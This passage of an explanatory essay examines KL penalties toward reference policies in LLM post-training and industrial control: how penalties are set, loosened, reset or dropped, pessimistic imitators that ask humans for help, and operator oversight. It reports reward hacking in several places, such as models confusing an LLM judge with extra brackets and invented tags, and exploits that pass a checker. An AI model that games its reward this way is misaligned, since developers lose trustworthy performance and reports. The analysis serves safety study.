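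The experiment also didn't test the effects of novelty or the amount of training data. The agents fell silent in an ordinary conversation, without any unprecedented event, and they all had the same reference model, so the results can't show whether a model trained on more text would have been harder to exploit. The agents could also have fallen silent simply because language models readily continue any pattern that has started to repeat.

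Cohen and colleagues published the experiment in conference proceedings in 2025, and no replication seems to have appeared since. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader compared the result to adversarial images, which are altered very slightly to fool a classifier. The reader suggested penalizing behavior that looks abnormal at any scale, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation, where a silent teacher would certainly stand out. The reader acknowledged that this idea would need testing.

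Another objection in that discussion was that this kind of restraint works only until someone wants an AI system to do what people can't. Curing malaria, for example, might take steps no person would think of. Cohen and colleagues concede much of this. They hope for performance somewhat better than human and not catastrophic, and accept that the penalty could rule out the best possible performance.

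### A cloned operator in an upset

Cohen and colleagues don't discuss industrial plants, so applying their argument there is an inference. Plant engineers call an abnormal condition, such as a failed pump or a runaway temperature, an upset. Plants spend little time in upsets, and some of the worst have never happened, so a plant's data historian may hold few or no examples of how operators respond to one.

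A well-calibrated clone would spread its probability over many moves in an upset, because it would have little data from upsets. As with inconsistent operators, the wider spread would loosen the penalty. If the clone's standard deviation rose from 2 points in normal running to 10 in an upset, a limit of 2 nats that had allowed a valve move of 4 points would allow one of 20. The penalty would be weakest when restraint matters most. The controller's value estimate would also be least reliable then, for the same lack of data, so the controller could make a large, harmful move even if its optimizer had no strategy for exploiting the weak penalty.

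Neural-network clones can fail in the opposite way. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) fitted networks to demonstrations of robot tasks such as opening a door with a mechanical hand. The networks predicted a fairly small spread near the demonstrations and almost none elsewhere. If a valve clone's spread were 0.1 points, a 2-nat limit would allow a move of only 0.2 points, so the controller would have to stay close to the clone's guess even in a situation missing from the clone's training data. According to Rudner and colleagues, setting a minimum spread is not enough, because the penalty still pulls the policy toward a bad guess.

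Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from the data, helped simulated robots learn faster and perform better. But the robots could try actions and learn from the results. When a controller can't experiment safely, an optimizer could exploit the looser constraint that comes with this wider uncertainty.

Testing the clone on records that engineers held back from training would not reveal either fault, because those records come from the same kind of operation. Good results on recorded data can mislead for another reason. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that when actions vary continuously, as valve positions do, a simple cloned policy can make exponentially larger errors when it runs than in training, even in a stable system.

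### What operator records leave out

In *Workflow mining of operator audit trails*, Schmidt, Gärtler and colleagues used six months of historian data from a medium-sized power plant that generates about 80 million events a year. The data included an audit log of the operators' actions, but the researchers had to infer why the operators intervened. For each intervention, they compared the sensor readings just before it with long-run averages and treated any signal that differed by more than a threshold as a possible cause. This method can't find a cause that no sensor registers, such as a strange noise or a phone call from the maintenance crew.

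The reasons may be written down somewhere else. In *Smooth operation*, Tan, Schmidt and colleagues describe a Norwegian oil platform where operators had to search shift logs by hand to find out whether a problem had happened before. Records from the platform show that operators restarted a pump several times after it had tripped, or shut itself down. Service reports from previous years helped them establish that low suction pressure was causing the trips. A clone trained only on the audit trail would probably learn to keep restarting the pump.

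Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) add in *Managing the unexpected* that plants log manual interventions but rarely analyze them, and that the way they record the data can make it hard to learn much about operators' behavior. This matters most for upsets. Plants typically leave recovery from safety alarms to people because the possible causes are so varied. That variety also makes these cases the hardest to interpret, though they are where a clone of the operators' behavior most needs good examples.

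The records contain mistakes too. Schmidt and colleagues mention operators who ignore the recommended sequence for starting or stopping equipment. According to *Decision Support System for an Intelligent Operator of Utility Tunnel Boring Machines* (2021), past operators' actions are probably not the best choices.

A KL penalty only weakly discourages a controller from repeating such lapses. Suppose operators skip flushing flammable gas from a vessel in 1 start-up out of 50, and the proxy reward favors fast start-ups. Skipping the step every time adds only ln 50, or 3.9 nats, of KL divergence per start-up. If the controller is allowed more divergence than that and has no separate safety constraint, it has a strong incentive to skip the step every time.

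Engineers can try to clean the data first. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) argues that human demonstrations inevitably contain mistakes and noise. Its method assumes that people may have meant to show slightly different actions, and looks for a simple, consistent policy that would explain what they did. In *Imitation Learning from Operator Experiences for a Real time CNC Machine Controller*, models trained on a month of production data from a computer-controlled cutting machine smoothed out noisy behavior by its operators. Smoothing helps if the irregular moves were mistakes, but it could remove the operators' most skilled work if they were responding to something that wasn't recorded. Engineers can't tell which it was from the records alone.

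### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a reference policy that declines to guess. They take it from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. An ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of its candidate models. This one is pessimistic and uses the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives to an action:

pessimistic probability of a = minimum of ν(a) over all serious candidates ν

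The imitator ranks the candidates by weight and counts one as serious if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every candidate ranked above it. For each action, the imitator uses the lowest probability that any serious candidate gives it. These probabilities add up to less than one whenever the serious candidates disagree, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

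Suppose three candidate models of an operator remain, and α is 0.05, which is low enough to keep all three.

| | Weight | Leave valve alone | Open it slightly | Open the bypass | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.6 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model B | 0.3 | 70% | 30% | 0% | – |
| Model C | 0.1 | 60% | 10% | 30% | – |
| Ordinary average | | 81% | 16% | 3% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 60% | 10% | 0% | 30% |

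A policy that opened the bypass every time would diverge from the ordinary average by 3.5 nats, but any policy that ever opened it would have infinite divergence from the pessimistic imitator.

If one of the serious candidates is an exact model of the operators, the pessimistic probability of an action is never higher than the operators' own. A policy's divergence from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as large as its divergence from the operators, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the operators. This guarantee holds even though the divergence doesn't satisfy the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do."

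The true model remains a serious candidate forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its starting weight. If w is 1 in 1,000, setting α to 1 in 100,000 makes that probability at least 99 percent. But the guarantee covers only closeness to the operators. A budget of several nats still lets rare events become common, and the reference still includes the operators' real mistakes.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also prove that requests for help become rare:

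sum over all time of (probability of asking)³ ≤ |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |A| is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, the imitator can't keep asking at a steady rate forever. But with the values above and 10 actions, the limit is 2.4 × 10²⁰. A controller that makes one decision a minute could ask every time for longer than the age of the universe without exceeding it.

A toy example went far better. The imitator learned to choose restaurant features for a travel agent's three fussy clients, starting from about half a million candidate models. Over 20 runs, it queried the agent an average of about 487 times in roughly 12,300 requests, and no client quit. The researchers had included the true model among the candidates, which a plant engineer could not do.

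In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, an online discussion of the method, a commenter argued that an imitator with N candidate models may have to ask about all N decisions if each wrong model makes its mistake on a different one, and N could be astronomically large. One of the paper's authors agreed about the worst case but found it far-fetched, because most wrong models would soon make a visible error and each observation would eliminate many of them at once.

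Nobody can build this imitator yet, because the ideal version has to weigh every possible program. Allowing only programs that run quickly makes the calculation possible in principle but still impractical. An engineer could instead use a handful of separately trained networks as the candidates. Cohen and colleagues hesitate to endorse that where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities. The collapse that Rudner and colleagues found suggests how this approach might fail. Networks trained on the same records could all be confident during an upset, and if they agreed, the controller would not ask for help. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also concede that in many settings no candidate will match the demonstrator exactly, and a plant that several crews run in turn is probably one of those settings.

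Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, present a related method that developers can already run. It needs several models that can report the probability of any output. The algorithm draws an output from one of them at random and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all the probabilities)

where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If it accepts nothing in R tries, it gives no answer. Suppose three models give an output probabilities of 0.3, 0.001 and 0.001, and s is 2. The algorithm would accept that output only about 1 percent of the time.

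The chance of a harmful output is at most R times the average chance for the s safest models, even if the others are malicious and nobody knows which they are. Like a quantilizer's cap, this limits a ratio, so harms that are rare under the safe models stay fairly rare. However, the algorithm will often give no answer if the safe models overlap very little, and Kalai and colleagues warn that this may happen even with harmless language models. Several clones of one plant's operators would probably overlap more, but they would share the gaps in that plant's historian.

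### Who answers the request

A chatbot can decline to answer, but a reactor's controller still affects the plant while it waits for help, because the reaction continues with the valves where they are. During an upset, leaving them there may be a bad decision.

Some requests for help seem unavoidable. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study settings where a mistake can be irreparable. They prove that, in general, an algorithm is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe unless it keeps asking a mentor for help. The exception is when the mentor's behavior belongs to a class of policies that an algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless.

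*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that asks a mentor for help when its situation is unlike any it has seen. Over time, its average performance approaches the mentor's and its requests become rare. But the guarantee weakens quickly as the state takes more numbers to describe. With 20 numbers, halving the bound on the agent's average shortfall takes about 4 trillion times as many steps.

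These guarantees compare the agent with its mentor, who must show in real time what to do in the current state. In a plant, the mentor would be an operator, who may be out of practice for the reasons Bainbridge gave. As the controller learned, the operator would get fewer requests, and those would come from the least familiar situations. If a hurried operator made a poor move, the imitator would update on it as evidence of the trusted behavior.

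Amazu and colleagues simulated such a moment at a formaldehyde plant. In their most difficult scenario, a temperature control failed, and participants had to keep the reactor from shutting down for 18 minutes while many alarms went off. An upset that spread across a site might also lead several controllers to ask at the same time. A commenter in the online discussion had a similar worry about many AI systems all stopping to wait for people.

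A plant with such a controller might have to hand the controls to its operators on ordinary days too, giving up some savings to keep them in practice. Training simulators could provide part of that practice, and *Shadow operator* (2023) reports that they are already common in control rooms. But operators can rehearse only the upsets that somebody thought to include in the simulator.

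## Setting, loosening and removing the penalty

Every limit described so far depends on how far a policy may move. Developers and engineers have to choose that distance even though they cannot measure the true reward, and they tend to revisit the choice whenever the penalty seems to be holding back performance.

### Choosing the strength

A fixed penalty weight determines how much is subtracted from the reward for each nat of divergence from the reference policy. It doesn't fix the total divergence, which also depends on the scale of the rewards. If scores on a new set of prompts vary twice as much, the same weight can allow four times the divergence. Published weights are therefore hard to compare. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, give 0.001 to 0.05 as the typical range for RLHF, while Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1 for summarizing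 news.

Developers also can't rely on adjusting the penalty weight in one direction until results stop improving. In *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO*, Lian (2025) trained models on a number puzzle at several weights and found that performance did not consistently rise or fall as the weight increased.

An adaptive weight, like the one Ziegler and colleagues used in some experiments, varies to keep the policy at a chosen distance from the reference policy. But it controls only the average distance. A policy with a target of 10 nats could diverge by about 1,000 nats on one response in 100 and by almost nothing on the others. The weight also falls whenever the policy is closer than the target, which pushes the policy away from the reference even when there is little to gain. Cohen and colleagues instead set a hard limit for each conversation, which rules out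 the 1,000-nat response, but their agents still behaved badly with only 10 or 20 nats of divergence.

LION's dial leaves the choice to the person running the plant.

### A dial that sets itself

An expert who looks after many plants may not have time to tune λ for each one. Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023), in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, therefore extended LION to tune λ automatically. Their new version, AutoLION, tries different values on the running system and keeps one that gives a high return. They compared seven search methods on 19 datasets, 16 from the industrial benchmark and three from simulated robots.

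The most cautious search follows the hypothetical user in the original LION paper, who stops raising λ as soon as the return drops. It hardly ever did worse than the old policy, but it ended with the lowest returns of the seven searches. A more relaxed version keeps raising λ until the return falls below the old policy's, then goes back to the best setting. It lost almost as little return during the search and came close to the best final returns. Another search starts at λ = 1, where the controller optimizes freely, and works downward. The remaining four are general-purpose optimizers that try settings across the whole range, and one of them did best when the search could try only a few settings.

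In the original procedure, a LION user could lower λ because the behavior felt wrong, even if the return was good. The autopilot removes this option, which was the part of the procedure that had most to do with predictability, and its searches respond only to the return. Swazinna and colleagues write that avoiding dangerous states matters most in a safety-critical system, but all four measures they use to compare the searches are based on returns. Some of the searches would also be unpleasant to work beside, because one begins by running the least restrained controller and others could jump between very different settings from one trial to the next.

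Trying settings on the real system can correct the model's overestimates, because overrated settings will produce lower returns than the model predicted. It can't correct an error in the reward itself. If a setting saves energy by neglecting something the reward leaves out, the search will choose that setting.

Swazinna and colleagues expect users to take over in critical situations or whenever they wish. A user who takes over in an emergency will have to deal with a controller setting that somebody else's software chose, a position close to the one Bainbridge thought unreasonable.

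### Reasoning models without a penalty

Developers now train many language models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a program can check. A common method is GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which samples several responses to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. GRPO originally included a KL penalty, but developers often leave it out.

In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues report that Z.ai dropped the penalty for GLM-4.5 and the Allen Institute for AI dropped it for Olmo 3, while Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, kept it for stability. Smaller projects have also dropped it. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) sets the weight to zero because adding a penalty did not improve performance,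 and *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) simply lists a weight of zero among its training settings.

There are two good reasons to loosen or remove the penalty when training a language model to reason. First, a model that has never written long chains of reasoning must move far from its starting point to learn how, and the penalty discourages that. Second, a program that checks a final answer is usually harder to exploit than a learned reward model, so the penalty is less necessary.

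*Scaling Up RL* (2025), a technical report from the chipmaker NVIDIA, defends keeping a very small penalty, with a weight of 0.0001. The researchers argue that removing the penalty mostly suits raw base models. They started from a model that could already reason coherently, and found that the penalty kept training stable and the model's outputs diverse.

Developers who keep a KL term may still not be holding the model near familiar behavior. According to *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the methods that trained the Kimi models in effect penalize distance from the most recent version of the policy. This keeps each update small but does not limit how far the policy can move from its starting point over many updates.

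*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, used GRPO to train specialist models for areas such as mathematics and programming, with settings close to those in its earlier work. It then trained one final model to minimize a weighted sum of its KL divergences from the specialists, more than ten in all. Each divergence is averaged over the trained model's outputs, as usual, but the references are heavily optimized models. A low divergence therefore shows that the final model has learned from the specialists, but it is not evidence that the model behaves in ways people already knew.

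Without a KL term, GRPO and PPO still restrain each update by clipping. They stop rewarding a change in an action's probability once the ratio of new to old probability passes some limit, such as 1.2. Lian points out that the ratio can still go past this limit, because the objective is flat beyond it and has no gradient to bring the ratio back. Clipping also doesn't measure how far the policy has moved from the original model, because the old probability comes from the policy that generated the latest batch.

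### What removal gains and costs

Ackermann and colleagues trained two small models on grade-school mathematics with two kinds of reward. In one set of runs, a program checked the answer. In the other, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters was given the correct answer and graded each response from 1 to 5. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

| Restraint | Program, 0.5B model | Program, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
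|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient regularization | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

When a program did the checking, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and made almost no difference to the larger model's. When a judge did the checking, the larger model trained without the penalty ended far below where it started. In the runs without the penalty, the researchers saw models confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. They repeated the small-model runs with three random seeds but report no spread for the larger model, so the exact figure of 1.9 percent may not mean much, though the direction of the effect is hard to doubt.

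Gradient regularization did best in every column. It also adds little computing time. Each update took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, in runs where writing the responses took more than 7 seconds. But it has no reference policy, so the model is free to behave in ways nobody has seen. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that, because it only avoids sharp changes in the reward, it could favor a wrong answer if the reward is wrong over a wide, flat region. It looks like a good replacement for a developer who wanted the penalty only to prevent reward hacking, but not for one who also wanted predictable behavior.

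Removing the penalty can also make a model forget. In *APO*, Hong, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to reason about images. Without the penalty, the model learned faster and scored higher on visual mathematics for most of the run, but its scores then began to fall while the penalized model's kept rising. The unpenalized model was also less stable and did worse on general tests unrelated to the training. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why models forget without the penalty. When the penalty's weight is zero, the objective does not depend on the original model, so nothing in it favors keeping skills that the reward does not test.

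Removing the penalty affected stability most in a very simple task. Kaddour (2026), in *Target Policy Optimization*, trained small networks with GRPO to reverse a sequence of tokens, rewarding only a perfect result. Leaving out the KL penalty raised the error rate from 14.5 to 66.6 percent for sequences of 7 tokens, and from 27.6 to 92.5 percent for 8. But the penalty here measured distance from the policy that had just written the responses. The result is therefore evidence for taking small steps, not for keeping a model near its starting point.

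A penalty sometimes reduces the damage from reinforcement learning without preventing it. *Where to Look* (2026) trained a model to move toward a target viewpoint in a scene. The model succeeded 24.8 percent of the time before reinforcement learning, 15.0 percent after training with a penalty weight of 0.05, and 9.4 percent after training with a weight of 0.01.

*Wrong the Same Way* provides the clearest case of a stronger penalty lowering accuracy. A tiny network learned 64 multiplication problems from a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, training cut the share of accepted answers that were wrong from about 13 percent to 2.5 percent. The checker rejected any given wrong answer on the other 63 problems, and training on those made the network less likely to give that answer even on the one problem where it was accepted,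 because all the problems share the same parameters. The stronger penalty undid this by restoring the original mix of answers.

When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, none of them trained the network to avoid it. In that case, at a moderately higher learning rate, the share of wrong answers rose by about 60 percentage points, and the original mix would have been much better. Whether the penalty helps therefore depends on whether the reference behaves better than what training would otherwise produce, which developers seldom know beforehand. The network had only about 100,000 parameters and wrote two-digit answers, so the study demonstrates the mechanism but does not predict how large models will behave.

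On this evidence, dropping the penalty is reasonable when the reward is hard to exploit and the developer tests for forgetting, but unwise when the reward comes from a judge or a learned model. None of these experiments measured whether people could predict what the trained models would do.

### Failures that a fixed reference does not prevent

Keeping the penalty does not guarantee stability. Che and colleagues study a scoring rule meant to discourage made-up answers: a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses some larger amount, and declining to answer scores 0. Suppose a model answers 88 percent of questions and is right 60 percent of the time when it does, and a wrong answer costs 4. Each answer then scores 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 on average, or −0.88 per question. A model that always declines scores 0, and its divergence from the original is only

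ln(1/0.12) = 2.1 nats

At any penalty weight below about 0.42, total silence therefore beats the original behavior, and the typical weights are far lower than that.

Ideally, the model would answer only the questions it is likely to get right. Che and colleagues prove, for a simplified model, that training can instead drift toward refusing everything. As the chance of answering approaches zero, the reward's influence on that chance and the penalty's pull back toward the original model shrink by the same factor, so the penalty fades just when it is needed. In their tests, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped, within ten training steps, answering questions it could still solve. The reversed divergence used in the driving studies would not have this fault, because it becomes infinite if the model never does something the reference often does. Che and colleagues recommend making the model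 always answer and report its confidence, and filtering out low-confidence answers only once the model is in use.

Huang and colleagues found a different weakness by constructing a case in which the original model already gives the best response at least about one time in six. A basic form of reinforcement learning drives that response's probability close to zero before it recovers, even though the average reward rises the whole time. This kind of training tends to reinforce whatever the model already does often, so a common, fairly good response can displace a better one. The number of steps needed to recover grows exponentially as the developer demands a result closer to the best possible.

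A KL penalty toward the original model doesn't help in this case. The penalty has to be weak for the policy to get close to the best reward, but a weak penalty starts to pull the policy back only after it has almost stopped producing the best response. A strong penalty would preserve that response but keep the policy near its starting point.

### Resetting the reference

Developers can avoid this choice by resetting the reference. They train under a fairly strong penalty for a while, replace the reference with the current policy, and repeat. NVIDIA's researchers adopted resets because the KL term had begun to dominate the training loss and the model had nearly stopped changing. They usually reset when validation scores fell or stopped improving, and trained one model through eight successive runs. The model gained about 15 points on mathematics and 14 on programming. The researchers also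 changed the training data and the rewards between runs, so the resets account for only part of the gain.

If each round of training reaches its optimum, the rounds combine in a simple way. Each one multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β), so after t rounds

π(y) = ρ(y) · exp( t · r(y)/β ) / Z

where ρ is the original reference. This is the best policy for a single round with a penalty weight of β/t. Ackermann and colleagues derive this result, and *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) describes the penalty in round m the same way, as the original weight divided by m.

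In the earlier three-response example, the bad response that the reward model overrated stayed rare at a weight of 5. The table shows what happens if the developer keeps that weight but uses each round's result as the reference for the next.

| Rounds completed | Probability of the bad response | Divergence from the latest reference (nats) | Divergence from the original (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
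| 1 | 2.5% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 14.1% | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 49.9% | 0.10 | 1.67 |

After five rounds, the policy is the same as one trained once with a penalty weight of 1. A developer who watched only the penalty would never have seen it exceed about 0.1 nats.

The gap grows quickly in the Gaussian case too. Suppose each round moves the policy's mean by one standard deviation without changing its spread. Each new policy then has a divergence of 1²/2, or 0.5 nats, from the latest reference. After ten moves in the same direction, the mean is ten standard deviations from the original and the divergence is 10²/2, or 50 nats, although the ten penalties add up to only 5. If the moves went randomly up and down, the final divergence would average 5 nats, but an optimizer keeps moving in the same direction as long as the reward keeps rising. If an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the original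 policy, a limit of 0.5 nats keeps its probability below about 5 percent, while a divergence of 50 nats could let it happen every time.

Resets also reduce the penalty on exploits. Making a one-in-a-million exploit certain requires a KL divergence of 13.8 nats from the original reference. If the exploit's probability has reached 1 in 100 when the developer resets the reference, making it certain requires a divergence of only 4.6 nats from the new one.

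In practice, resets can improve the true reward. Ackermann and colleagues trained four models to summarize posts and used a stronger reward model's scores as the true reward. For one model, resets raised the share of summaries that scored above the human-written ones from 62 to 78 percent. Two of the other three gained 8 and 16 points. Lowering an ordinary penalty's weight did not produce these gains, even though the two methods have the same optimum. The researchers think the training path explains the difference, because long training within each round settles the policy in a region where the reward is more accurate. The advantage disappeared on a broader set of instructions, where their largest model won 49.2 percent of comparisons with resets and 52.8 percent with an ordinary penalty.

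Huang and colleagues give a theoretical argument for resets. If each round comes close enough to its optimum, the model keeps a reasonable chance of giving the best response, and its average reward approaches the maximum. For example, if each round reaches its optimum exactly, the penalty weight is 1, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the original model gives the best response one time in six, then 18 rounds bring the average reward to within 0.1 of the maximum. Their full guarantees for practical algorithms cover only a simplified kind of model. The theory also defines the best response as the highest-scoring one, so if that response is an exploit, the same theorem implies that resets will lead the policy to it.

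### A controller trained on its own records

The reference policy can change without anyone deciding to change it. Once a learned controller runs the plant, the data historian fills with the controller's own moves. Engineers who retrain on recent data then keep the new controller close to the old one, and the operators' behavior gradually drops out of the training data. DeepThermal's training records covered only one or two years, and after two years of automatic control, a window of that length would contain almost no human decisions.

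Suppose engineers retrain regularly, and the penalty lets each new controller move one standard deviation beyond the average setting in the recent records. If operators make none of the recorded moves, the setting drifts by one standard deviation every time, without limit. If they make a tenth of them, they pull the average back a little each time, and the drift levels off where

distance = 0.9 · distance + 1

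which is 10 standard deviations from the operators' usual setting. If they make half the moves, it levels off at 2. A modest amount of human data therefore makes a large difference, but operators who step in only during upsets would supply very little, and would supply it out of practice. This is arithmetic and not a result from a real plant, where equipment limits or a falling return might stop the drift much earlier.

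The calculation assumes a squared-distance penalty. A KL penalty could have the opposite effect, because a deterministic controller's records have almost no spread, so any departure from them would incur a very large penalty. The next controller would be kept close to the last one's behavior, including its mistakes.

Engineers could limit both problems by recording whether an operator or the controller made each move, and by keeping a model trained to imitate the original operators as a second reference. That model would slowly go out of date as the equipment changed. If the controller's distance from it grew, engineers would have to judge how much of the growth was due to changes in the plant and how much to changes in the controller.

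### Why the pressure to loosen grows

A penalty reduces reward most when the optimizer has found something much better than the familiar behavior, and it can almost entirely block solutions that the original model would almost never produce. Suppose a correct solution earns 1, everything else earns 0, and the penalty weight is 0.1. If the original model writes a correct solution once in 1,000 attempts, the best penalized policy writes one 96 percent of the time. If the original model succeeds once in a million attempts, the figure is only 2.2 percent.

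Halving the penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the probability of a one-in-a-million correct solution from 2.2 percent to 99.8 percent, so a developer with hard problems to solve has a strong reason to do it. But the same change raises the probability of a one-in-a-million exploit by just as much if the checker accepts it.

Hong and colleagues build this loosening into their method. They multiply the penalty weight for a correct response by

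1 − exp( e · (d − 1) )

where d is the share of the model's attempts at that problem that failed. If half the attempts failed, the weight falls to 74 percent of its normal value, and if nine tenths failed, it falls to 24 percent. Together with a penalty on long wrong answers, this raised reasoning scores by an average of 7 percent over the original model while general test scores also improved. With a reliable checker it seems a sensible design. With an unreliable one, it would give the largest discount to rare responses that pass on problems the model can't otherwise solve, and some of those would be exploits.

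The incentive to raise the divergence budget grows as the optimizer improves, even if the problems stay the same. For normally distributed rewards with a standard deviation of σ, raising the budget from 10 to 20 nats adds about 1.85σ to the largest possible gain in proxy reward. A better optimizer or a better model of the plant may distinguish more sharply between good and bad plans, which would increase σ. Tripling σ would triple the gain from doubling the budget. However, Aouad and colleagues' result implies that beyond a certain budget, none of that gain need reflect better actual performance.

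Google's engineers expected to widen their cooling system's operating range as the technology matured. A record of safe operation is a fair reason to do so, although it covers only the old range. Developers who loosen, reset or drop the penalty can at least keep measuring the total divergence from the original model and re-examine samples whenever it grows.
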